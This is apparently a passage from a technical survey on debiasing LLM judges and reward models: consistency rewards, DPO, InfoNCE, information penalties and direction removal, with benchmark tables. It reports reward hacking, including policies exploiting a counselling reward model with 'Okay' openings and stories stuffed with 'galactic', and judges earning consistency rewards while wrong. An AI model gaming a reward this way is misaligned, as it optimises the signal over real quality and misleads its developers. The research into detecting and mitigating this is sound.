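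Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026), in *MJ1*, adapted the consistency reward to judges that compare images as well as text. Their judge first describes the images, then lists the claims in each answer, checks the claims against the descriptions, and finally evaluates and scores both answers. To test consistency, a program swaps the answers and relabels the judge's notes to match. It deletes the evaluation and scores, and the judge writes these last parts again. The total reward is

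**reward = format (0 to 0.2) + correctness (0 or 1) + consistency (0 or 1)**

A judge that picks the same answer after the swap gets the consistency point even if that answer is the worse one. A consistently wrong judge therefore gets the same reward as one that is right but inconsistent. Whitehouse and colleagues' reward avoids this by requiring both verdicts to be right. Kumar and colleagues limit the problem by skipping examples on which every original output is wrong.

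The swap also does not test part of the judge's reasoning. If the judge describes an answer more favourably because it came first, those favourable notes move with the answer in the swap. The judge can then prefer the same answer again and earn the consistency point, even though position influenced the verdict.

After training, the judge's accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2, a set of 4,000 comparisons, rose from 58.5% to 77.0%, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's 76.3%. The researchers report that the judge picked the first answer about twice as often as the second before they added the consistency reward, and nearly equally often afterwards. However, they didn't train a version without this reward to compare on the benchmark. The judge also learned from 70,000 examples and a new reasoning format, and the format alone raised accuracy by 1.7 to 3.8 points in tests without training. The reward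 may have fixed the position bias, but its share of the 18.5-point gain is unknown.

A judge can learn from its own consistency without being given any labels. In *ConsistRM*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a judge write eight verdicts on each pair, then combined their average with the judge's labels for that pair from earlier rounds to form a new label. Verdicts that matched the new label earned 1 and the others lost 1. Matching verdicts could earn another 0.1 if their reasoning resembled the reasoning in the other outputs.

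With Qwen3-4B, the share of JudgeBench pairs that the judge got right in both orders rose from 50.0% to 56.1%, compared with 51.1% for reinforcement learning on existing labels. With Qwen3-8B, the advantage over reinforcement learning on existing labels was only 1.5 points, or about five pairs. Using the judge's own majority verdicts as labels is risky for cues other than order. If confident wording misleads the judge in most of its verdicts on a pair, the label will be wrong and training will reinforce the bias. Cue-bearing pairs avoid this because their labels come from outside the judge.

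### Three stages in FairJudge

*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate training stage for each of three goals: following the criteria, resisting superficial cues, and giving compatible results when scoring and comparing answers.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning on judgments that include an explicit rubric, a list of the criteria that the judge should apply. The second uses direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of judgments. Each pair concerns the same question and answers, after a change to something like their order, length or formatting. The preferred judgment y⁺ comes from a stronger judge, and the rejected one y⁻ comes from the judge in training or a weaker one. The loss is

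**loss = −log σ(β·[log(π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻))])**

where π and π_ref are again the judge in training and a fixed reference copy. This is the Bradley-Terry loss with a different kind of score. A judgment's score is now the logarithm of how much more probable it has become since the start, multiplied by β. The loss therefore falls as the preferred judgment gains probability relative to the rejected one.

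The rejected judgment may not be biased, because a weaker judge can also err by misreading the answers. This stage may therefore teach better judging in general as well as resistance to cues. If the stronger judge is biased, the training will pass on that bias.

The third stage uses GRPO to make a judge's scores agree with its comparisons. A judge might give two answers the same score when it reads them separately, yet prefer one when it compares them. The researchers call their reward a consistency reward, but the formula compares each output only with a reference, not with the judge's other output. The reward is 2 for a correct comparison and 0 for a wrong one. For a score, it is 2 minus the distance from the reference score, with a minimum of 0.

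For example, suppose the reference scores are 8 and 6, and the judge correctly prefers the first answer in a comparison. Scores of 9 and 7 would each be off by one and receive a reward of 1. So would scores of 7 and 7, even though the tie contradicts the comparison. The reward can improve consistency only indirectly, by making both scores and comparisons more accurate.

Yang and colleagues removed the stages one at a time to see what each contributes. The table shows how often the resulting judges agreed with the reference verdicts on three tests. People wrote the reference verdicts for the PandaLM test.

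| Training | PandaLM (%) | JudgeLM (%) | FairJudge's own benchmark (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-VL-8B) | 69.6 | 73.8 | 66.4 |
| Without the supervised stage | 74.1 | 76.3 | 68.6 |
| Without DPO | 75.7 | 77.6 | 68.2 |
| Without GRPO | 74.5 | 76.8 | 68.9 |
| All three stages | 76.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 |

The full training did best on all three tests, but no single stage was essential. Removing DPO, the stage meant to reduce bias, lowered scores by only about one point on PandaLM and JudgeLM. It lowered them by just over three points on the researchers' own benchmark, where sampling error is about three points either way. On all three tests, removing the supervised stage lowered the F1 score more than removing GRPO did, although the researchers describe GRPO as the most important stage. The F1 score gives equal weight to wins for either answer and ties.

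One row of these results is also uncertain. It gives four figures for the judge without the supervised stage on the researchers' own benchmark, but an appendix gives the same figures for a different setting of the judge. At least one of the two labels is probably wrong.

The ablation measures agreement with reference verdicts and doesn't add or remove any cues, so it can't show whether the DPO stage made the judge less biased or just more accurate. The ICML 2026 abstract of *FairJudge* claims a reduction only in "selected non-semantic biases".

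## Contrastive learning for judges that output a score

A discriminative judge writes no reasoning, so training can only change its scores. For these judges, Zhou and colleagues add the cue-laden answers to the ordinary rejected answer as extra wrong options, and compare the chosen answer's score with all of their scores in a single calculation.

### The InfoNCE loss

Write s⁺ for the score of the chosen answer, s⁻ for the score of the ordinary rejected answer, and s₁ to sₙ for the scores of the n cue-laden rejected answers. The loss, called InfoNCE, is

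**loss = −log [ e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + e^(s⁻/τ) + e^(s₁/τ) + … + e^(sₙ/τ)) ]**

where τ (tau) is a temperature that the developer fixes in advance. Zhou and colleagues use 0.5. The fraction is the probability of picking the chosen answer from the whole set, if higher scores make an answer more likely to be picked. With three answers and equal scores, the probability is one third and the loss is 1.10.

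If there is only one rejected answer, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(s⁺/τ) gives

**loss = −log [ 1 / (1 + e^(−(s⁺ − s⁻)/τ)) ] = −log σ((s⁺ − s⁻)/τ)**

With one rejected answer per prompt, InfoNCE is the Bradley-Terry loss with every score gap divided by the temperature. Apart from this scaling, the two losses differ only when a prompt has at least two rejected answers.

Zhou and colleagues (2024) used "contrastive training" to mean adding misleading wrong answers to ordinary fine-tuning, not training with this kind of loss.

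### How hard the loss pushes each answer

Suppose the judge gives the chosen answer 1.0, the ordinary rejected answer 0.2 and a cue-laden rejected answer 0.9. With τ = 0.5, the three exponentials are 7.39, 1.49 and 6.05. The chosen answer's exponential is 49.5% of their sum, so the loss is 0.70.

The derivative of the loss with respect to a score measures how strongly training pushes that score. For a rejected answer, it is that answer's share of the total, divided by τ. The table compares this with the derivative of a hinge loss that has a margin of 1 and is applied to each rejected answer separately.

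| Answer | Score | Share of total | InfoNCE | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 1.0 | 49.5% | up 1.01 | up 2 |
| Ordinary rejected | 0.2 | 10.0% | down 0.20 | down 1 |
| Cue-laden rejected | 0.9 | 40.5% | down 0.81 | down 1 |

InfoNCE pushes the cue-laden answer's score down about four times as hard as the ordinary one's. The hinge loss pushes both down equally, because both are less than one point below the chosen answer. If the cue-laden answer scored 1.4, and so beat the chosen one, the ratio would rise to 11 under InfoNCE but stay at 1 under the hinge loss.

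Part of this difference comes from the temperature and the shape of the curve, not from comparing all the answers at once. Two separate Bradley-Terry pairs with the same temperature would already give a ratio of 2.7.

The difference matters because wrong answers with cues often score high. When Zhou and colleagues added cues to the pairs in JudgeBiasBench, the average gap between the chosen and rejected answers shrank for all seven discriminative judges they tested. It fell from 2.64 to 1.44 for Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2, but only from 9.15 to 8.54 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B.

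Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) give a starker example in *DynaCF*. They trained a judge based on Qwen3-4B with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and tested it on RM-Bench. It scored the correct answer higher in 91.3% of the pairs where that answer had the more elaborate style, but in only 41.3% of the pairs where the wrong answer did. The hinge loss would push equally hard on every rejected answer still inside the margin, whereas InfoNCE concentrates on the answers that currently mislead the judge.

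InfoNCE also recalculates these pushes at every step, so it pushes an answer less once that answer's score has fallen. *DynaCF* offers indirect evidence that such updating helps. Its method removes surface features such as formatting from the chosen answer and measures how much the score gap changes. The more the gap changes, the less weight the pair gets in training. Calculating the weights once, before training, lowered accuracy on the hard pairs from 41.3% to 38.5%, while recalculating them throughout training raised it to 50.0%, and accuracy on the easy pairs barely changed.

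InfoNCE concentrates on rejected answers with high scores, which is a drawback when a label is wrong. If an answer labeled as worse is actually better, a good judge will give it a high score, and InfoNCE will push that score down especially hard. Checking the generated answers is therefore probably more important with InfoNCE than with the hinge loss.

The pushes in the table also apply to scores, but training changes the judge's parameters. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the Bradley-Terry loss changes the parameters less when the judge represents the two answers similarly in its final layer. Even among pairs with the same score gap, updates were larger when the representations were further apart. Updates were weakest for reasoning questions, where one small mistake can separate a right answer from a wrong one. Dividing each pair's loss by the distance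 between its representations improved results on RewardBench's reasoning questions by more than 5%.

The same algebra holds for the final layer under InfoNCE. If the cue-laden answer is a quarter as far from the chosen answer as the ordinary rejected answer is, the two have about the same effect on that layer, despite the fourfold difference in the table. This should matter most when the cue-laden answer is a light rewrite of the chosen one. Zhou and colleagues train on newly written answers, which probably differ more from the chosen answer.

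### How much the bias fell

Zhou and colleagues compared bias-aware training with hinge-loss training on judges based on two models. The bias-aware version used InfoNCE, with one answer full of superficial cues for every ordinary rejected answer.

| Base model | Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Injected accuracy (%) | BSR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hinge, ordinary pairs | 77.0 | 56.9 | 33.3 |
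| | Hinge, with OffsetBias | 77.4 | 60.9 | 29.6 |
| | Bias-aware | 75.5 | 80.5 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hinge, ordinary pairs | 79.8 | 60.0 | 31.2 |
| | Hinge, with OffsetBias | 78.4 | 63.5 | 27.7 |
| | Bias-aware | 77.2 | 83.7 | 9.3 |

Bias-aware training cut the BSR by more than 60% for both models, while OffsetBias lowered it by less than four points. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points for Qwen and 2.6 for Llama.

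These figures cover nine of the twelve cues, leaving out position, the claimed majority and the inserted pause for thought, which all require two answers in one prompt. The 12.2% is therefore not directly comparable with the 10.8% for the generative judge based on the same model, because that figure covers all twelve. An answer could itself claim that most people agree with it, but JudgeBiasBench doesn't test whether that sways a discriminative judge.

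An average over nine cues can also hide a serious weakness. Statements of gender or race account for 624 of the 3,004 test pairs. According to Zhou and colleagues, these statements appear in worse answers during training but in better answers in the test. A judge that learned to penalise them would therefore do badly on those pairs. The overall BSR of 12.2% could mean that identity statements reversed 59% of the right verdicts on their pairs while the other seven cues reversed none. That is an extreme case, but readers can't tell how close it is to the truth without separate results for each cue.

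When Zhou and colleagues repeated the training with Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the BSR of the discriminative judges stayed low and changed only slightly with size. Accuracy rose with size, so the smaller judges were worse at recognising the better answer but about as hard to mislead. This may be because recognising a cue is easier than finding an error, and even a small judge can learn to do it.

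### Data or loss

The bias-aware judges differ from the baseline in both their training data and their loss. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with every combination of data and loss to separate their effects. The table shows the BSR for each combination.

| | Without cue-laden answers (%) | With cue-laden answers (%) | Effect of the data (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 33.3 | 14.4 | −18.9 |
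| InfoNCE | 30.4 | 12.2 | −18.2 |
| Effect of the loss (points) | −2.9 | −2.2 | |

The added data account for 18 or 19 points of the improvement, and the new loss function accounts for two or three. A developer who kept the hinge loss and added the answers containing superficial cues would get about 90% of the improvement.

Zhou and colleagues say InfoNCE helps because it compares the chosen answer with the ordinary and cue-laden rejected answers at once. But without cue-laden answers, there is only one rejected answer per prompt, and InfoNCE reduces to the Bradley-Terry loss with a temperature. It still beat the hinge loss by 2.9 points in that setting, slightly more than it did with two rejected answers. The advantage may therefore come from the shape of the loss function, since the hinge loss falls to zero once the score gap reaches the margin, while the Bradley-Terry loss never quite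 reaches zero.

The advantage may also be partly chance. With about 2,300 originally correct verdicts per judge, sampling error alone is between one and two points either way for each BSR. Results also vary between training runs. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) trained the same reward model five times with different random seeds, and its accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs had a standard deviation of 1.2 points. That is a different test, but it suggests that a gap of two or three points between single runs is weak evidence. The effect of the data is far too large for chance to explain.

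Wang and colleagues' main experiment also shows how much the training data matter. They kept the Bradley-Terry loss and the same preference pairs, and changed only how much each pair counted. They estimated how giving a pair more weight would affect a judge's errors on RM-Bench, then chose weights to raise accuracy on the benchmark's hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, while accepting lower accuracy on its easy pairs. After retraining, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the hard pairs and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on the easy ones, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Because they used RM-Bench to choose the weights, the gain might be smaller on a new test.

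An older comparison of losses suggests the same, although it measured general accuracy rather than bias. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) trained Gemma-2-27B with eight losses on the same 80,000 pairs. On RewardBench, the plain Bradley-Terry loss scored 93.8%, the version with a temperature 93.7% and the hinge loss 93.3%. Changing the data had a much larger effect. With the Bradley-Terry loss, the same model scored 71.7% on the trick questions when trained on an older set of 700,000 pairs, and 91.4% when trained on the new set. Some prompts in the new set overlapped with the test, but a judge retrained without most of the overlapping prompts still scored 89.9%.

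Using four cue-laden answers for every ordinary rejected answer, instead of one, lowered the BSR only from 12.2% to 11.3%, and scores on the general benchmarks fell slightly. Zhou and colleagues suggest that too many cue-laden answers dilute what the judge learns about quality. The worked example shows how this could happen. The ordinary rejected answer receives 20% of the total downward push when there is one cue-laden answer, but only 6% when there are four that each score 0.9.

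### A correct ranking without equal scores

InfoNCE rewards a judge for scoring the chosen answer above the rejected ones. It never compares two equally good answers that differ only in a cue, so it doesn't require the judge to give them the same score. A judge can rank every training example correctly and still add or subtract points for the cue.

Suppose a judge gives a correct plain answer 3.0 and a wrong plain answer 0.5. The table shows the loss for three possible values of the cue, again with τ = 0.5. The wrong answer with the cue is the second rejected answer. The last column shows how the judge would score a correct answer with the cue, a combination that doesn't appear in training.

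| Points for the cue | Wrong answer with the cue | Loss | Correct answer with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 1.0 | 0.025 | 3.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.013 | 3.0 |
| −2 | −1.5 | 0.007 | 1.0 |

All three judges rank the training answers correctly. A model trained with the 0.5-bonus judge as its reward could still increase its reward by adding the cue to good answers. The judge that subtracts two points has the lowest loss, even though it scores correct answers with the cue far too low. The hinge loss with a margin of 1 is zero for all three judges, so it wouldn't distinguish between them.

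This may help explain why, after training on cue-laden data, adding cues to the test pairs raised accuracy more for the InfoNCE judge (5.0 points) than for the hinge judge (1.8 points). A judge that subtracts points for cues would gain accuracy on the many pairs where the worse answer has the cue.

Adding the cue to some of the chosen answers too, or training on ties, would counter this, but developers who use ranking losses often leave ties out. *Skywork-VL Reward* (2025) describes a judge for answers about images and text. The judge's pairwise loss teaches only relative ranking, so its developers excluded pairs of equal or nearly equal quality as ambiguous.

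The tie loss that Srivastava and colleagues use does require equal scores. In one version, they applied it to an answer and its paraphrase, which should differ in style but not in content. Ordinary training doesn't ensure such consistency. *reWordBench* (2025) found that leading reward models were brittle under small edits that preserved the meaning, and that adding a constraint during training (regularisation) made them more consistent.

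### Cues that the training data lack

Zhou and colleagues test their judges on the same cues they used in training, but a model that learns from a judge's scores may exploit other cues. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, observed this with two Bradley-Terry reward models, one for counselling and one for creative writing.

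The counselling reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences. Over 200 steps of training a model on its scores, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. The reward kept rising, but the model's score on MindEval, a separate test of counselling, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. In creative writing, almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Neither pattern fits any of the cues in JudgeBiasBench.

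Baldo and colleagues then retrained the reward model on the behaviours they had discovered, but this did not prevent reward hacking. They had more success looking for new exploits while the counselling model was still training. Every five steps, a language model read a sample of answers and could propose a penalty for a habit the reward model seemed to favour. A separate judge subtracted half a point whenever an answer showed a penalised habit. With these penalties and the original reward model, the counselling model ended at 3.80 on MindEval.

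## Penalising the cue inside a reward model

Baldo and colleagues left their reward model unchanged and subtracted penalties from its scores. A developer can also build a penalty into the reward model's training by adding a term to the loss that penalises the model for using the cue, or for representing it at all. The preference pairs stay the same, so nobody has to write new answers.

### Early methods for length

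Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, used a technique called product of experts, in which two models are trained together with a loss that depends on their combined score. The main model had 7 billion parameters and the other 560 million. The researchers added random noise to the small model's input, which blurs a text's meaning but not its length, so the small model should learn length and the main model should learn the rest. After training, they discarded the small model.

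This method requires no measurement of length, but it removed only part of the bias. The correlation between length and score fell from 0.28 to 0.22 for a main model based on LLaMA, and from 0.39 to 0.30 for one based on BLOOMZ. The second model may also learn more than length. In one test with BLOOMZ, it picked the answer labelled as better about 67% of the time, almost as often as the main model. Either length predicted the labels very well, or the second model had also learned something about quality, which left the main model with less training signal for it.

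Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave a single reward model two outputs, a quality score and a length score. The usual Bradley-Terry loss applies to their sum, so the length score can account for labels that merely follow length. A second loss separates the two:

**length loss = |ρ(quality score, tokens)| − ρ(length score, tokens)**

Here ρ is the Pearson correlation over a batch of answers. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score has a correlation of 1 with length. A third term keeps the weights of the two outputs orthogonal. Only the quality score serves as the reward.

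On unseen pairs, the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, and accuracy hardly changed (69.2%, against 70.1% for an ordinary reward model). But the new model was still much more accurate when the chosen answer was longer (82.4%) than when the rejected answer was longer (45.4%). The ordinary model's figures were 86.8% and 39.3%, so removing almost all of the correlation closed less than a quarter of the gap. The correlation is calculated across answers to many different prompts, whereas accuracy depends on comparing two answers to the same prompt. Some of the remaining gap may be legitimate, if the preferred answers were more clearly better in the pairs where they were longer.

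A correlation penalty can also miss a bias. If a reward model gives two extra points to both very short and very long answers, the correlation with length can be zero even though length affects the score. Matching whole distributions avoids this problem. *Beyond Reward Hacking* does this to encourage counterfactual invariance, using maximum mean discrepancy, a penalty that can detect any difference between two distributions. Like any demand for invariance, this penalty can also erase real differences in quality.

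### Penalising information about the cue

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, base their penalty on mutual information. The mutual information I(A; B) measures how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about A, and it is zero only when the two are independent. Their method, DIR, aims to

**maximise I(preference; instruction and answers) − λ·I(preference; cue)**

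where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The main experiments use λ = 1.

Neither quantity can be calculated directly. For the first, ordinary training is enough, because lowering the Bradley-Terry loss raises a lower bound on the information about the preference. The second needs an upper bound, so that pushing the bound down also limits the true value. Li and colleagues get one in two steps. The reward model computes its preference from its hidden states, the numbers in its last layer before the score, so the preference can't contain more information about the cue than the hidden states do. A small classifier q then tries to predict the cue from the hidden states. If bᵢ is the cue label of pair i and Hᵢ stands for its hidden states, the estimate for a batch is

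**estimate = mean over i of [log q(bᵢ | Hᵢ) − mean over j of log q(bⱼ | Hᵢ)]**

The first part is high when the classifier predicts each pair's own label well. The second part measures how well the same predictions fit labels from the whole batch.

The length label shows only whether the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one, because exact token counts are hard to predict from hidden states. The classifier has two layers, and its input is the chosen answer's hidden state minus the rejected answer's.

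Suppose a batch has two pairs, and the chosen answer is longer in one and shorter in the other. If the classifier gives the right label a probability of 90% for both pairs, the estimate is −0.11 − (−1.20), or about 1.10. At 60% the estimate is 0.20, and at 50% it is zero.

The estimate is also zero if the hidden states reveal the cue but the classifier is too poor to notice. It is therefore a dependable upper bound only while the classifier is good, and the training has to alternate:

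1. Compute the hidden states for a batch of pairs.
2. Update the classifier for one or more steps, so that it predicts the cue better.
3. Update the reward model to lower the Bradley-Terry loss plus λ times the estimate.

The classifier's learning rate is 500 times the reward model's, which helps it keep up as the hidden states change. Training took about a third longer than it ordinarily would. The paper's penalty formula has a minus sign before the estimate, which would reward the model for encoding the cue. This is presumably a misprint, since the text describes the opposite.

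### Results for length and formatting

Li and colleagues trained a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 80,000 preference pairs. On RM-Bench, the correlation between length and score was 0.533 with ordinary training and 0.468 with DIR, the lowest of the methods they compared. Length still accounted for about 22% of the variation in scores, down from 28%. On the benchmark's hard pairs, the DIR model was right only 47.9% of the time, and an earlier method based on a correlation penalty did equally well.

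The chosen answers in the training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones, so the ordinary model's tendency to score longer answers higher didn't simply come from an overall pattern in the labels. Li and colleagues see this as a weakness of the Bradley-Terry objective itself. But the correlation between length and score pools answers to different questions, and some kinds of question may attract both longer answers and higher scores.

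Pooling answers across prompts can hide a length bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier method that fits a curve of score against length and subtracts it from the score. Across five reward models, the method reduced the average size of the pooled correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four strongest models now tended to score shorter answers higher, and in three of them the new correlation was larger in magnitude than the old one.

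The results for formatting look much better. Li and colleagues took 71,600 pairs and added some that falsely labelled a bold or list-formatted answer as better than the same answer without formatting. These made up only about 2% of the data, but the ordinary reward model then preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. With DIR, the figures were 51.2% and 52.0%, close to the ideal of 50%.

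Deleting the falsely labelled pairs worked just as well against the bias, giving 49.0% and 52.5%. Li and colleagues argue that deletion harms the reward model in other ways, because its average over four parts of RewardBench was about 78%, compared with 84% for ordinary training and 89% for DIR. Removing 2% of the pairs, all of them mislabelled, seems unlikely to lower the average by six points, so other differences between the runs may have contributed. This was also an easy case for a penalty, because the added pairs differed only in formatting, which was unrelated to quality. Length would be harder to penalise, since longer answers often contain more information.

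Language models trained with DIR's reward models also performed better. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each reward model's scores and averaged its results over nine benchmarks. The average was 66.20 with DIR, 63.31 with a standard Skywork reward model, 63.14 with the product of experts, and 62.83 before this training. On Arena-Hard, the DIR-trained model's answers averaged 679 tokens, down from 754 for the original model.

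TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, accounts for more than three quarters of DIR's improvement over the original model. The score on it rose from 32.6 to 55.9 with DIR and to 49.0 with the standard reward model. Training on 20,000 general prompts is unlikely to have taught the model that many facts, so much of the rise probably reflects a change in how it words short answers. On the reading test RACE, the DIR-trained model scored 62.0, below the original model's 66.5. DIR's advantage over the standard reward model comes mostly from TriviaQA, RACE and a test of instruction following. With a second starting model, DIR again had the highest average, 59.25 against 56.94.

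Li and colleagues also applied DIR to a sycophantic opening phrase and showed that a developer can penalise several cues at once by adding a classifier for each.

### A guarantee and its assumptions

DIR discourages the hidden states from containing the cue but can't prove that they don't. Ng and colleagues, whose work on varied groups of labellers appeared earlier, also prove a result for a cue that the developer can label. It concerns the hidden factors behind a text, such as its accuracy or tone, and rests on four assumptions:

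- The text fully determines the factors, because the process that turns factors into text is reversible.
- The factors worth keeping are statistically independent of the cue label.
- The label affects the other factors strongly enough that any event involving them becomes more or less likely when the label changes.
- The learned model reproduces the joint distribution of texts and labels exactly.

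Under these assumptions, the method recovers all the information in the factors worth keeping and none from the others, so a reward model trained on the result can't respond to the cue.

The second assumption is the most restrictive for judging. If complete answers tend to be long, completeness is not independent of length, so the method treats it as part of the cue and discards it. The method is guaranteed to remove the cue, but it may also discard information relevant to quality. Without a cue label, the proof instead assumes that each labeller's reward is a linear function of the hidden factors, that every labeller cares about all the factors worth keeping, and that each cue fails to sway at least one labeller.

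In practice, the learned factors match the true ones only approximately. On artificial data with known factors, the two sets predicted each other with an average R² of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect. For text, Ng and colleagues used two small, older models, BERT and GPT-2, to split each answer into a part to keep and a part to discard, and penalised any dependence between the kept part and the cue label.

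They tested the resulting reward models on data where the link between cue and quality was weaker than in training, or reversed. In the first test, the cue was the phrase "Yes, you are right." In the second, positive shoe reviews in the training data mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. The new method's worst-case accuracy was 63% on the first test and 60% on the second, compared with 47% and 31% for ordinary reward models, and 54% and 34% for the method from *Beyond Reward Hacking*. Random scores gave 49% on both. Only the new method clearly beat chance on both tests, though not by much.

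### Removing a direction from a finished model

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, removed cues from reward models that were already trained. Their method needs two sets of texts that differ in the cue, and a few hundred examples can be enough. They average the hidden states of each set, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that represents the cue. They then replace each hidden state h with

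**h′ = h − (p·h)·p**

The new state has no component along p, so nothing that varies only in that direction can change the score.

The length test paired wrong answers to school mathematics problems with two correct ones, one averaging 171 words and a wordier version averaging 477. The table shows how often five reward models scored the correct answer above the wrong one.

| Reward model | Short, before (%) | Long, before (%) | Short, after (%) | Long, after (%) |
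|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 78.9 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 84.5 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 81.9 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 75.3 | 69.8 |

The older DeBERTa model gave longer answers higher scores and had no real skill at these problems, so without the length direction it was no better than chance. Removing the direction from the four newer models, which penalised long answers, reduced that penalty in all four and barely affected their accuracy on short answers.

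AllenAI-Llama-8B is listed in the JudgeBiasBench results as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2. In that benchmark, lengthening the worse answer and shortening the better one reversed 38% of the model's correct verdicts. It therefore seems to favour length in general questions and penalise it in mathematics. On RewardBench 2, removing the length direction raised the correlation between its scores and length from 0.37 to 0.44, because the correction mostly gave points back to long answers. A model's scores can therefore correlate positively with length even when it penalises length, and lowering that correlation is not always an improvement.

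The method also worked well for hedging. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average, and removing the direction for uncertainty almost eliminated the drop. The models still preferred the direct version when they could identify an answer as correct. Position bias, meaning sensitivity to where the right option appears in the question's list of choices, shrank clearly in some models and hardly changed in others.

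Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model answered correctly on its own, then added a user's wrong suggestion. The models preferred the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement didn't fix this sycophancy, because agreeing with the user is sometimes right. On one set of questions, the removal lowered AllenAI-Llama-8B's agreement with wrong suggestions only from 55% to 52%, but lowered its agreement with helpful ones from 78% to 20%.

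The reward models also tended to favour or penalise the writing styles of particular language models. The correlations between style and reward were weak on average, at about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual styles. Fein and colleagues argue that no single direction could remove this bias, because style is entangled with content and its effect varies between prompts.

Removing the length direction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. When each reward model picked the best of 64 answers to a mathematics problem, the share of correct picks rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

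### Penalties compared with contrastive training

All these methods require some knowledge of the cue, but the kind differs. For contrastive training, a developer has to describe the cue well enough for a language model to write wrong answers that carry it. DIR requires every pair to be labelled for the cue. A program can label length or bold type, but people or another judge would have to label a confident tone, and they might make mistakes. Removing a direction requires far fewer examples, but they must differ in little besides the cue. The product of experts requires only that the cue be easier to learn than quality, so it is hard to control what the method removes.

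Contrastive training adds new preference labels that count against the cue, so it depends on those labels being correct. A penalty can override false labels, as it did for bold text, but it can also override true ones.

If the better answer is also the longer one in 80% of pairs, and the two answers come in random order, a perfect judge's preferences carry 0.19 nats of information about which answer is longer. DIR's objective therefore penalises that judge even if it doesn't use length. To bring the penalty to zero, the judge would have to pick the longer answer half the time, and so get at least 30% of the pairs wrong. DIR's actual training is milder, because the classifier's input is always the chosen answer's state minus the rejected one's. A quality signal that is equally strong whether the chosen answer is longer or shorter doesn't help the classifier predict length. But the difference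 in completeness probably does depend on whether the chosen answer is longer, so the penalty still discourages the model from representing completeness.

Contrastive training has no penalty term for the cue, so the judge still learns from ordinary pairs to reward completeness, though it may also learn to mark good answers down for being long. Li and colleagues didn't compare DIR with training on answers full of superficial cues, so their results don't show which approach loses more real quality.

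A penalty on one cue can also strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on a reward model's scores, minus a penalty for each token. With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. The model also became more confident, and its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%, although its score on the multiple-choice test MMLU didn't change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy. The penalty probably discouraged hedging because hedging takes extra words. It was applied to the score instead of the hidden states, but removing length inside the reward model could have the same effect.

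Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed test set can't reveal such a shift, even if the true quality of every answer is known. The same corrected reward model can improve one language model and harm another. They recommend using it to train at least two different models, or to select from their answers, and then checking length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

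## Ignoring a cue versus holding it against an answer

Training a judge to ignore a superficial cue, such as headings or citations, may instead teach it to mark down answers that have the cue. A test that puts the cue only on worse answers can't reveal this overcorrection. A model trained on such a judge's scores would learn to avoid headings and citations even where readers need them.

### Why one-sided data teach rejection

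Take the training pairs in which exactly one answer carries the cue, and let r be the share of them in which that answer is the worse one. Suppose the content alone gives the answer with the cue a probability p of being better. If the content and the cue are independent signals of which answer is better, Bayes' rule combines them as

**odds that the answer with the cue is better = p/(1 − p) × (1 − r)/r**

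These odds favour the answer only if p is greater than r. When r is one half, the second factor equals 1, so the cue adds no information and the best judge ignores it. When r is 0.9, the best judge rejects the answer unless its content makes it more than 90% likely to be better. When r is 1, the judge can reject every answer with the cue without reading the content.

In Zhou and colleagues' training data, every new answer written to carry a cue is rejected. Many chosen answers in the ordinary pairs are also long or formatted, which weakens the link between those cues and rejection. But few ordinary answers begin with a statement of the writer's race or cite an invented book, so for those cues r is probably close to 1.

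Newer methods still use this design. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes an automatic way to find superficial features that a reward model rewards. The researchers then rewrite answers to add one of these features, use the rewrites as rejected answers, and fine-tune the reward model on the pairs. They don't add the feature to the chosen answers.

### Making the cue uninformative

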